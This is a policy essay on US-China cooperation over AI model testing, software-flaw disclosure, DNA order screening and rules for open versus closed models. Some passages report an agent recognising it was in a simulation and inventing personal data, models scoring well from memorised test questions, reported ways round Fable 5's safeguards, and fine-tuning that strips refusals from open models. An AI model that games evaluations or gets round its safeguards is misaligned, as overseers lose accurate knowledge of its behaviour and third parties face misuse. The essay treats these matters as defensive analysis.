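- **Luck.** One model solved 45 of 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others.

### A worked example

Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory each download the same open-weight model and run it on the same 200 public hacking puzzles. They choose a model from a third country, such as one from France's Mistral, so neither team has to defend its own country's product. CAISI reports that the model solved 62 percent of the puzzles, and the Shanghai lab reports 45 percent.

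The teams first check whether the 17-point gap between their scores could be due to chance. With 200 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap is more than three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The teams then exchange written protocols, including the model version, prompts, tools, limits, number of attempts and scoring rules. The Shanghai team adopts CAISI's choices one at a time and reruns the test after each change.

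| Change to the Shanghai test | New score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 17 points |
| Scoring: accept correct answers that have an extra space or full stop | 50% | 12 points |
| Prompt: use CAISI's instructions, which tell the model to plan first | 56% | 6 points |
| Tools: install a program missing from the test computer | 59% | 3 points |
| Language: restore a file name that the translator had changed | 61% | 1 point |

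The last percentage point is a difference of two puzzles, which could easily be due to chance. These figures are invented, but the network's testers ran into similar problems with scoring, prompts, tools and translation. The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to matter, since a better prompt raises the score only if the scoring program recognises the extra correct answers. CAISI could therefore make the opposite changes to its own test and see whether its score falls to 45 percent.

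Shanghai would want to correct the scoring rule, the missing program and the file name because they are mistakes. The prompt is a choice, so both teams should report scores with and without it. The teams also shouldn't remove every difference in language. When they test safeguards, a model may refuse a request in English but comply in Chinese, just as Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers depended on the language. Officials would need to know both results, since both would be correct.

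Even published scores for the same model can differ. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in early July, and two weeks later the joint assessment with Britain reported 24 percent. A different setup could explain such a gap, which is nearly as large as some of those in the example.

The American, British and Singaporean teams needed weekly meetings in October and November 2024 to run the tests and compare results. As rivals, American and Chinese teams would probably take longer, and each would want to run the other's code on a computer cut off from its own networks. They should also agree not to publish each other's results without permission, because Shanghai would have little reason to send another protocol if Lutnick used the first one to advertise American models.

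The exchange has worked if the two teams test the next open-weight model separately and their first scores agree. It would also be a good sign if either team changed its normal practice because of something the other had shown it. If they exchange only documents that anyone could already download, they have learned nothing from each other.

### Could it help the other side?

Exchanging test methods would probably do little to help China build stronger models, though an American official might worry that it would. Knowing how to test a model can raise its score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. But such a prompt draws out ability that the model already has, and developers have a strong incentive to find good prompts themselves.

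Sharing the tasks themselves would be riskier, because a developer can train a model by having it attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding success. A large private collection of hacking tasks with automatic scoring would be excellent training material. Each side should keep such collections to itself and share only their design, a few harmless samples and the scores.

The other worry is that developers would learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. A model trained on the test questions may score well from memory. Each side could guard against this by writing its own secret questions to a common design. If a new model scores 85 percent on the shared questions and 60 percent on the secret ones, it was probably trained on the shared set, provided that the two sets are equally hard. Testers can check the difficulty by running both sets on models finished before the shared questions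 existed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's own, but that is weaker evidence of training on test questions, because DeepSeek may have reported only the benchmarks that suited it.

A model can also behave better because it recognises a test. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. One agent invented personal data for a fake application for a Social Security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Details of how testers make a simulation convincing could help a developer train a model to recognise simulations, so the two sides should guard those details almost as carefully as working attacks.

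Refusing any exchange is also risky. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in their behaviour and security. In that case, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers tested their models better before publishing them. But the committee is unlikely to welcome an exchange with China, since it says in the same report that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. Bessent could most easily defend an exchange that began with public benchmarks and with methods the United States already shares with nine other governments.

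## Sharing defences against cyber and biological misuse

Defences may be easier for rivals to share than test results. When one country finds a software flaw and shares the fix, the other country's programmers can read the code and try it themselves. They do not need to trust anyone's test results or know how strong the first country's AI models are. The first country benefits too, because websites in both countries run much of the same free software and criminals attack all of them.

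The main difficulty is timing, because a software patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and break into systems that haven't been patched yet. Making that comparison used to require a skilled person. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation in which AI turns newly released patches into working attacks without human help.

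A recent flaw in Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers, shows how long systems can stay vulnerable after a repair is published. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and in mid-October 2026 Linux's developers published a repair that changed only four lines of code. Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By early November someone was scanning the internet, apparently for servers with this flaw. If American officials had sent China the repair on the day it came out, Chinese hospitals could have used it, but Chinese hackers would also have learned where many American servers were weak.

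### One flaw from discovery to repair

PHP is a free programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. In August 2026 researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in it, as Che recounts in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. They told PHP's developers privately. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw gives the developers time to repair it before telling the public. The usual limit is 90 days or about 45 days after a repair is released, whichever comes first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

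The custom works only if nobody else finds or leaks the flaw in the meantime. Details of the PHP flaw leaked, and Amazon detected an attempted break-in days before the developers could warn the public. The developers rushed out a fix on 21 October, between 51 and 81 days after the discovery. In November, details leaked of another flaw Calif had found, this one in Java, and Oracle published a fix the same afternoon, Hackaday reports.

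Installing the PHP repair was slower still. Che cites figures from the internet-scanning company Censys showing that, a week after publication, the United States had repaired over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4 percent. One likely reason is that about 75 percent of the PHP installations that outsiders can identify in China run old versions, according to The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment*. China may therefore stay exposed for longer even when both countries receive a repair at the same time.

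### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021, China's ministries of industry and public security and its Cyberspace Administration issued a rule on software flaws that took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). The law firms Garrigues and Han Kun have summarised what it requires of suppliers. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the rule's two-day deadline for reporting flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

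| Stage | Usual practice in the United States | Practice in China |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The finder tells the developers; telling the government is mostly voluntary | A supplier tells the maker of a faulty component immediately and the ministry within 48 hours |
| Repair | Usually within 90 days | The supplier must repair its product promptly |
| Publication | Finder and developers agree on a date | Companies may not publish attack code before a repair exists |
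| Installation | Voluntary for most; federal agencies get deadlines for flaws under attack | Police can inspect whether operators have repaired known flaws |

Both governments can press for software flaws to be fixed. In November the US cybersecurity agency gave federal offices three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, according to Hackaday. In China, police inspections check whether known flaws have been fixed, under rules that took effect in October and replaced those of 2018, according to National Law Review's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026).

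The conflict is over officials learning of flaws before the public does. If a supplier in China reports a flaw to the ministry within two days and the repair takes 90 days, the ministry knows about the flaw for 88 days before the public does. The Tribune reports that China keeps one database of flaws with its national emergency response team and another with links to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign intelligence. About 1,400 flaws appeared in Chinese databases before anyone disclosed them publicly. This is good evidence that Chinese officials often learn of flaws early, but it does not show that Chinese hackers used this information.

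In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found one of the worst security flaws in a decade, in free software from the American nonprofit Apache. He told Apache, as is customary, but China's industry ministry punished Alibaba by suspending a partnership with it, because Chinese rules require companies that report a flaw to the developers to tell the ministry too.

The rule also makes it risky for foreigners to warn Chinese companies. Suppose PHP's developers want to give large hosting companies a week to prepare before they release a fix. If they include Alibaba, the details could reach the ministry five days before the release. If they leave it out, Alibaba's customers start fixing their systems a week later than Amazon's. The developers have a good reason to leave Alibaba out, so the rule can leave Chinese users less safe.

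American officials are not in a strong position to complain about secrecy, because the National Security Agency (NSA) itself bought security flaws and kept them secret. It reasoned that a flaw could be left open as long as nobody else knew about it. Che describes the Chinese rule as a response to this practice, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2013.

AI weakens the case for spy agencies in either country to keep software flaws secret, because someone else is increasingly likely to find the same flaw while the agency's own country is still open to attack. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw each month, it has a 46 percent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If better models raise the monthly chance to 20 percent, the yearly chance rises to 93 percent. OpenSSH's developers say they have already seen several cases where AI found a flaw and another researcher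 then found it independently.

### Project Glasswing and the refused request

Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos to search their own code for flaws, so they can fix them before attackers gain equally capable models. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

The first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. The NSA also had access. Even American companies could not all join at once, because the White House rejected a plan to add about 70, partly out of concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). In June Anthropic announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries, which brought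 the total from about 50 to about 200. The 150 that MacCarthy and Schonander mention are only the new members.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic and, for most members, could affect more than 100 million people. Tencent, whose WeChat app has over a billion users, would easily meet that standard. But MacCarthy and Schonander note that Glasswing included no Chinese institution. The Chinese think tank that Amodei turned down was fairly easy to refuse because it probably maintains no critical software. A company that makes software for Chinese hospitals would have a stronger claim to join.

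Anthropic can no longer decide on Chinese access alone, because as of July the US government had restricted the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep it off the agenda.

Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, warned in June of "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could use Mythos to search the software and critical systems China depends on, while Chinese companies had no comparable tool (AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). His argument is strongest for software that only China uses. Chinese users of PHP or Linux benefit when Glasswing's members repair those programs, but nobody in Glasswing has much reason to repair a Chinese payroll system, and the NSA might have a reason to look for flaws in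 it. Zhou also had a commercial interest in the warning, which he gave while presenting 360's own tool. The company says the tool has found 3,432 flaws, and Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them.

Washington objects that a model that finds flaws for defenders will find them for attackers too. Google says that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, since at least early September, more than two months before a repair existed. With Mythos, such a group could probably find more flaws of this kind. Anthropic could monitor how a Chinese member used the model, but it could not control where the member sent the results, and the 48-hour rule might require the member to send some of them to the ministry. The refusal is therefore reasonable, but the same argument does not justify withholding repairs that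 everyone else already has.

Glasswing's results suggest that access is not the most valuable thing to share. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 possible flaws in early November and marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, a security company, is openly sceptical of Glasswing, and the record may miss some repairs, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. Even so, the project finds flaws far faster than volunteers can repair them, and some maintainers of free software asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

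### Routes that need no access to the model

The table compares what the two countries could share, starting with the riskiest.

| What one side shares | What the other side gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | It can search all its own software | It can also search for flaws to attack |
| Private notice before a repair exists | Time to prepare | Its hackers get the same time |
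| Temporary protective measures, at publication | Protection for systems that cannot install the repair yet | Hints about the flaw |
| A repair, through the software's maintainers | The same repair as everyone else, at the same time | Slow installers stay exposed |
| Help with sorting reports and installing repairs | Faster repairs | Little |

The two governments should begin with the last three. An American company that finds a flaw in free software can send the maintainers a report and a proposed repair, and the maintainers publish the finished repair for everyone. Chinese users can then install it without access to Mythos or special treatment from the US government. Anthropic already works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports. Chinese and American companies could both pay for more of this work, because both depend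 on the repairs.

Maintainers are neutral in that they give every country the same repair, but many work through American foundations, which have to follow American law. Chinese officials may therefore want some maintainers and reviewers to be outside the United States. That would be better than creating a separate international office to collect secret flaws. Chinese researchers are allowed to report a flaw to the software's developers or to the ministry, but not to a foreign broker, and the office might count as one. Its collection of unrepaired flaws would also be a target for spy agencies.

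Temporary measures are useful where old systems are slow to repair. For example, Red Hat published firewall rules that guard against the Linux flaw by blocking a kind of internet traffic that has almost no legitimate users. The American cybersecurity agency and China's national emergency response team could send each other such instructions only once a repair comes out, so that neither side, including the ministry, would learn anything early.

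The United States also has a selfish reason to settle these habits soon. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) expects China to have a model equal to Mythos by the end of 2026, while IAPS, an American think tank, estimates February 2027. Chinese companies will then find many flaws in software that Americans use, and the 48-hour rule will apply to the companies' reports. American users will be safer if those companies are also in the habit of telling the maintainers immediately.

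China may make this harder. In October its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, and companies must already register before licensing any of them abroad. The proposals affect cybersecurity as well as AI models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A four-line repair would probably not count as a technology export, but an automated scanning tool might. The two governments could make an exemption for defensive work on free software the first agenda item for a working group on cyber.

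### Screening DNA orders

Kimmel would start with weapons misuse and non-state actors, the subjects that did best in his poll, because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. Their interests align only partly on cyber, since both governments' spies use software flaws. Kimmel warns that progress on repairing open-source software with new AI models would require close cooperation. A joint defence therefore looks easier to build in biology, even though cyberattacks are more frequent.

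Someone who uses AI advice to make a pathogen also needs biological material, and many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening works regardless of which model gave the advice, even if it was an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

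The United States has tied its screening rules to federal research funding. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with this funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but privately funded buyers could still use suppliers that don't. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July again called for screening, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

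China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register listed biological materials and equipment, and bars individuals from owning them. The law itself sets no rules for how companies should screen DNA orders. Some companies in both countries screen voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common screening protocol. One member, GenScript, has large operations in Nanjing.

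A shared practice could build on that protocol and cover companies that have not joined. It would need at least:

- **Sequences:** a common core list of dangerous organisms and toxins, and a minimum length of DNA that every supplier checks.
- **Customers:** proof of identity, a real institution, and a legitimate reason for ordering anything on the list.
- **Review:** a biologist who examines each match before the company ships the order.
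- **Refusals:** a contact in each country who warns other suppliers about a refused customer.
- **Checks:** records that inspectors can read, and harmless test orders that show whether a supplier's screening works.

Warnings about refused orders may be the most valuable thing to share. If each supplier catches a disguised order 80 percent of the time, a customer who tries five suppliers in turn has a 67 percent chance that at least one will miss it (1 − 0.8⁵). If the first supplier to refuse him warns the rest and they recognise him, his chance falls to 20 percent. If warnings don't cross the border, he can try again in the other country, where suppliers won't know he was refused.

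In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that some DNA screening programs no longer recognised the DNA that encodes them. They treated this like a software flaw, warning the programs' makers privately and helping to improve the programs before publishing the results. The improved programs still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work. American and Chinese specialists could exchange such improvements, but they should not give each other collections of sequences that still evade screening.

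Each government may also worry about what the other could learn from DNA orders. A drug company's orders can reveal its research, and American officials would not want a Chinese agency to see them. SecureDNA, a free screening system designed by American, Chinese and European researchers, including Andrew Yao, partly solves this by encrypting both the order and the list of hazards. The supplier does not see the full list, and the people who run the list do not see the order. Reports of refused orders would still have to name the customer, so the two governments would have to agree on how much evidence justifies a warning and how wrongly accused customers can have their names removed.

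### Measuring whether the defences work

When both countries use the same software, the same maintainers repair it, so the time from discovery to repair is the same in both. The two governments should therefore measure that time separately from the time each country takes to install the repair. In the PHP case, the repair took 51 to 81 days, and a week later the installation rates were over 25 percent and 4 percent. Companies such as Censys can count exposed systems from outside, so neither government has to trust the other's figures.

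Average repair times can mislead because they leave out the slowest repairs, which are not yet finished. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, but maintainers had by then repaired only 75 of the 530 it had reported. It would be better to publish the share of all reported flaws that maintainers have repaired after 30 and 90 days, and the share of exposed systems in each country that have the repair after a week.

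If China repaired 20 percent of its exposed systems within a week of the next flaw as serious as PHP's, that would be real progress, but the new rules on police inspections might be the cause. The governments could compare flaws for which they exchanged temporary measures with similar flaws for which they did not. They should also count the flaws that hackers attack before a repair exists. If that number rises among flaws that suppliers had to report to the Chinese ministry, but not among others, there will be much stronger evidence for American suspicion of the rule than there is now.

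Each year, inspectors could send the same harmless test orders to DNA suppliers in both countries, under names the suppliers do not know. They would record how many suppliers refused the orders, and how many hours passed before a supplier in Nanjing learned of a refusal in Boston.

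## Why the same rule costs open and closed developers differently

DNA suppliers in Boston and Nanjing sell much the same product, so a common screening rule would cost them about the same. But American and Chinese AI developers mostly deliver their models differently. The leading American models are closed, while the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. However, OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, and Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

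### What a developer can still do after release

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 shows how much a closed developer controls. Anthropic decided who could have an account. It kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). If it found a weakness, it could repair the model for every user at once. It could also shut the model down when the US government ordered it to cut off foreigners.

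These powers have limits. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time, so an order aimed at foreigners shut out Americans too.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up all of these powers over the copies that people download. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Users can also remove a model's refusals by training it further on examples of answers to harmful questions, which takes far less computing power than building the model did. Loke and Casper note in The Wire China that researchers have adapted open models for biological and cyber harm on small budgets. Many open developers also run their own online service, where they can monitor and block people, but a criminal can avoid it.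 Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

### Three kinds of cost

The cost of a safety rule to a developer has three parts:

cost = delay + (*p* × *V*) + lost means of correction

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator refuses the release, and *V* is what the developer loses if that happens. The last term is the expected cost of dealing with problems found after release, which is higher for a developer that can no longer repair or withdraw its model.

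Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer (all values in this example are invented). A closed developer that is barred from releasing the model loses all 100. An open developer that is barred from publishing the weights can still sell access to the model as a closed service worth 40, so it loses 60.

| Rule | Developer | Delay | Refusal | Lost means of correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
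| 30-day test before release | Closed | 10 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 12.5 |
| | Open | 10 | 15% × 60 = 9 | 5% × 60 = 3 | 22 |
| Duty to monitor users | Closed | 1 | 0 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 2 |
| | Open | 0 | 100% × 60 = 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Duty to withdraw a model on request | Closed | 0 | 0 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 1 |
| | Open | 0 | 100% × 60 = 60 | 0 | 60 |

The pre-release test costs the open developer less than twice as much as it costs the closed developer. The open model is more likely to fail because testers must assume someone will remove its safeguards, whereas a closed developer can add a filter during the month and try again. If a serious flaw emerges later, which happens 5 percent of the time in this example, the closed developer pays 10 to repair it, while the open developer pays 60 to compensate victims and rush out a replacement.

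The other two duties cost the open developer 30 and 60 times as much. It cannot monitor strangers' computers or delete files from them, so a law that requires it to be able to do so effectively bans it from publishing the weights, even if the law never mentions open release.

Small changes in the law's wording therefore matter a lot. If the law only required developers to stop distributing a dangerous model, the open developer could take down its own copy and ask other sites to do the same. If this cost 40 and had a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected cost would be 2 instead of 60. But the public would get much less protection, because copies already downloaded would still work.

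The result also depends on how much a developer would lose by switching to a closed service. If that service were worth 90 instead of 40, the duty to monitor users would cost an open developer 10. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can sell access to a closed model fairly easily. A start-up that relies on foreign companies running its model on their own servers would probably find the switch much harder. A rule that works against open release may therefore also favour China's biggest companies over their smaller rivals.

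### What a month's wait does to the gap

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A 30-day test would take about a quarter of that time. It could help or hurt open developers, depending on who else has to wait.

| Who waits 30 days | Gap between the best released models |
|---|---|
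| Nobody, or both sides | 4 months |
| Only closed developers | 3 months |
| Only open developers | 5 months |

The table assumes that developers keep working on their next models while testers examine the finished ones. In that case the wait delays every release by a month, and the delay does not grow with each new model. It can grow if a developer has to stop and rework a model after a failed test.

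The size of the gap is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch's collection *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, finds that Epoch's general measure has mostly shown a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1. CAISI estimated eight months for one Chinese model. Interconnects cautions that both Epoch and CAISI test programming in a simple setup instead of with the tools models train with. Depending on which estimate is right, 30 days could be anywhere from an eighth to a third of the gap.

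The American framework for early government access is voluntary. If China made a 30-day wait compulsory and American developers declined to wait, Chinese developers would fall further behind. American developers would be at a disadvantage if they waited and Chinese developers did not. The governments could avoid much of this by having testers start before a model is finished, while its developer is still preparing for release. Or each government could announce its waiting period and the date it takes effect, so that both start at about the same time.

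### Costs that fall on closed developers

Some rules are harder on closed developers than on open ones. If each country had to let the other's specialists test its leading models, the developer of a published open-weight model would give up almost nothing, because foreign specialists can already download it. American developers of closed models would have to give a rival's testers access to systems that the US government sometimes keeps even from allies. Chinese researchers do use American models, but MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, explains that they go through foreign intermediaries because American companies do not officially serve China. This access lets them ask a model questions, but not examine its weights or switch off its safeguards.

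A duty to disclose how a model works would also burden closed developers more, though the difference is smaller than it looks. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers publish their weights but mostly withhold the training data and the code that prepares it. They might therefore object to a rule on disclosing training data almost as much as closed American developers would. Publishing one model's weights also reveals little about the models a developer has not yet released.

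A closed developer's ability to withdraw a model can hurt its business, because its government can order a withdrawal. MacCarthy argues that the June order revealed a "kill switch" in American models, and that other countries will now be reluctant to rely on them alone. Closed developers pay less than open developers to comply with a duty to withdraw, but they may lose foreign customers because of it. The earlier table does not include this possible loss.

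### Whether to begin with open-weight models

Loke and Casper think open-weight models are a good starting point for coordination between the two countries. They propose a working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practices. If this went well, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later red lines for both open and closed models.

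Their case is partly that outsiders can easily inspect published weights, which reduces the need for trust. Both governments also want open models to succeed. Because people everywhere use these models, progress on them is harder to treat as a purely national gain. Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, even though China blocks the site. They warn that a serious incident could turn the public against open models in both countries.

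MacCarthy and Schonander agree that specialists should discuss how to make open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem. They object to using the talks to push China to restrict or abandon open release. Chinese officials would see that as a way to hold back their companies, and the United States does not restrict its own open models.

The two proposals are compatible until the working group starts writing standards. A standard for open-weight models alone would fall mainly on Chinese developers, even if an American company such as Google also had to meet it for some models. Loke and Casper recognise that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Covering closed models from the beginning would be a good protection against this.

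The argument about trust also has a problem, because outsiders can inspect an open model only once its developer has published it, and by then nobody can take it back. If American testers find that a new Chinese model gives dangerous help with viruses, they can warn people and influence the next model, but the dangerous one will stay in circulation. To prevent the release, they would have had to test the model while it was still private and as hard for outsiders to inspect as any American model. Easy inspection therefore helps two rivals compare test methods more than it helps them enforce a rule about what anyone may release.

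The working group should therefore begin with the technical question of how a developer can make safeguards that still work after strangers have modified the model. Both countries would benefit from an answer. MacCarthy mentions reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. The two governments can postpone the much more sensitive question of whether developers should publish their strongest models.

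### How American policy is changing

The order of 12 June against Anthropic was a forceful use of government power over closed models. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A trusted partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt almost every new release.

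The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. An open developer could make the first two promises, but it would rarely see malicious activity to report.

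MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. But Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both. The legal restriction had probably ended, since the letter is better evidence than MacCarthy and Schonander's account. Anthropic could still limit who used Mythos 5, by its own choice or by agreement with the government.

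OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it to a small group of vetted partners. MacCarthy calls this a "de-facto licensing regime", although the June executive order says it creates no compulsory licensing. No similar arrangement applies to American open-weight models. In July 2024, a government report recommended against restricting them, and a year later Trump's AI Action Plan said they had "geostrategic value".

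The United States is warier of Chinese open models. Xiao writes that American officials have considered additional security reviews for them, and MacCarthy notes that the Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems. So Washington encourages open release in general while trying to limit the use of the most successful open models. Chinese officials will be sceptical if American negotiators say that a rule on open-weight models is only about safety.

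### How Chinese policy is changing

In July, China seemed ready to restrict its strongest models. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models, including unreleased ones (cited in The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026). Analysts told Shen that new regulation might be imminent (*China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards "requiring its most capable AI models to be closed".

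Xi gave a speech in Shanghai that month that supported both sides of the argument. He called for openness and sharing, then for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating the call for openness as the whole policy and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

The draft export controls of 16 October show more clearly what officials have in mind, and they do not require any developer to keep its models closed. They would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

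- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both large enough to fall under China's planned export curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But technology that developers have already published would be exempt, and developers that want to publish a new model could get an automatic licence. Xinhua says this would let them release the model almost as soon as they file the paperwork. A separate provision would ban the export of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category.

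The duty to register exports in advance is already in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then completed open releases, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account. If so, registration has not stopped open release, though a government that wants to reassure the market has good reason to publicise such examples. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the promised automatic licences until the final rules appear. As of 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

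The government could later make the licence harder to get. Thorbecke takes roughly this view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, and thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply of open models without doing so now. Some developers are becoming more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest weights could be another example, but the company may also have wanted to earn more from the model.

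The American order and the Chinese draft restrict almost opposite things. The June order stopped foreigners from using an online service but left American developers free to publish weights. The Chinese draft covers the transfer of weights but, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains, not foreigners' use of a model through an app or online service. Each government has written rules for the way its own developers usually deliver their models. If the two agreed to "control access to dangerous models", each could claim to be doing so already while still allowing the kind of access that worries the other.

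### Ways to make a common rule fairer

It isn't obvious that a rule should burden all developers equally. If publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates more risk, a developer that does so should expect stricter conditions. But Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a rule that restricts only their companies, and a ban would destroy the benefits of open models. Universities can study them, hospitals can run them without sending records abroad, and Hugging Face's defenders used one against OpenAI's runaway agent. The two governments should look for rules that burden open release only where the danger requires it.

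A strict rule could apply only to models with a specific dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a virus. Most open models would then be exempt. The simpler thresholds in the Chinese draft have problems. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of the draft's computing-power threshold, so that test currently covers no released Chinese model. Developers can avoid the size limit by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test changes with the competition, so a dangerous model could stop being covered because other developers had overtaken it.

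A fixed capability threshold would also give useful warning. If a closed American model is the first to cross it, the best open models will probably follow about four months later, or six to seven months later for cyber capabilities. Both governments could use that time to repair software and prepare hospitals, but Chinese officials would need to know that the American model had crossed the threshold. The United States keeps its cyber thresholds secret, but it could tell them the date a model crossed one without revealing the test.

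A developer could stage a release by offering the model as a closed service for a month or two before publishing the weights. During that time it could watch how people misuse the model and fix the problems it finds. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson.

With the invented values used earlier, a month's delay in publishing the weights would cost the developer 6, because the closed service would still earn 40 percent of the model's value. If the developer discovers three in five serious flaws during that month, when each costs 10 to repair instead of 60, its expected cost from flaws falls from 3 to 1.5. It would therefore lose 6 to save 1.5. Most of the benefit goes to people whom the flaws would have harmed, so few developers would wait a full month unless their competitors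 had to as well, which a common rule could require.

**Filtered training data.** A developer can leave dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more infectious, out of a model's training data. A user who later removes the model's refusals can then get very little information about the subject from it. In 2025, researchers including Casper tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on biological threats, and they did no worse at other tasks.

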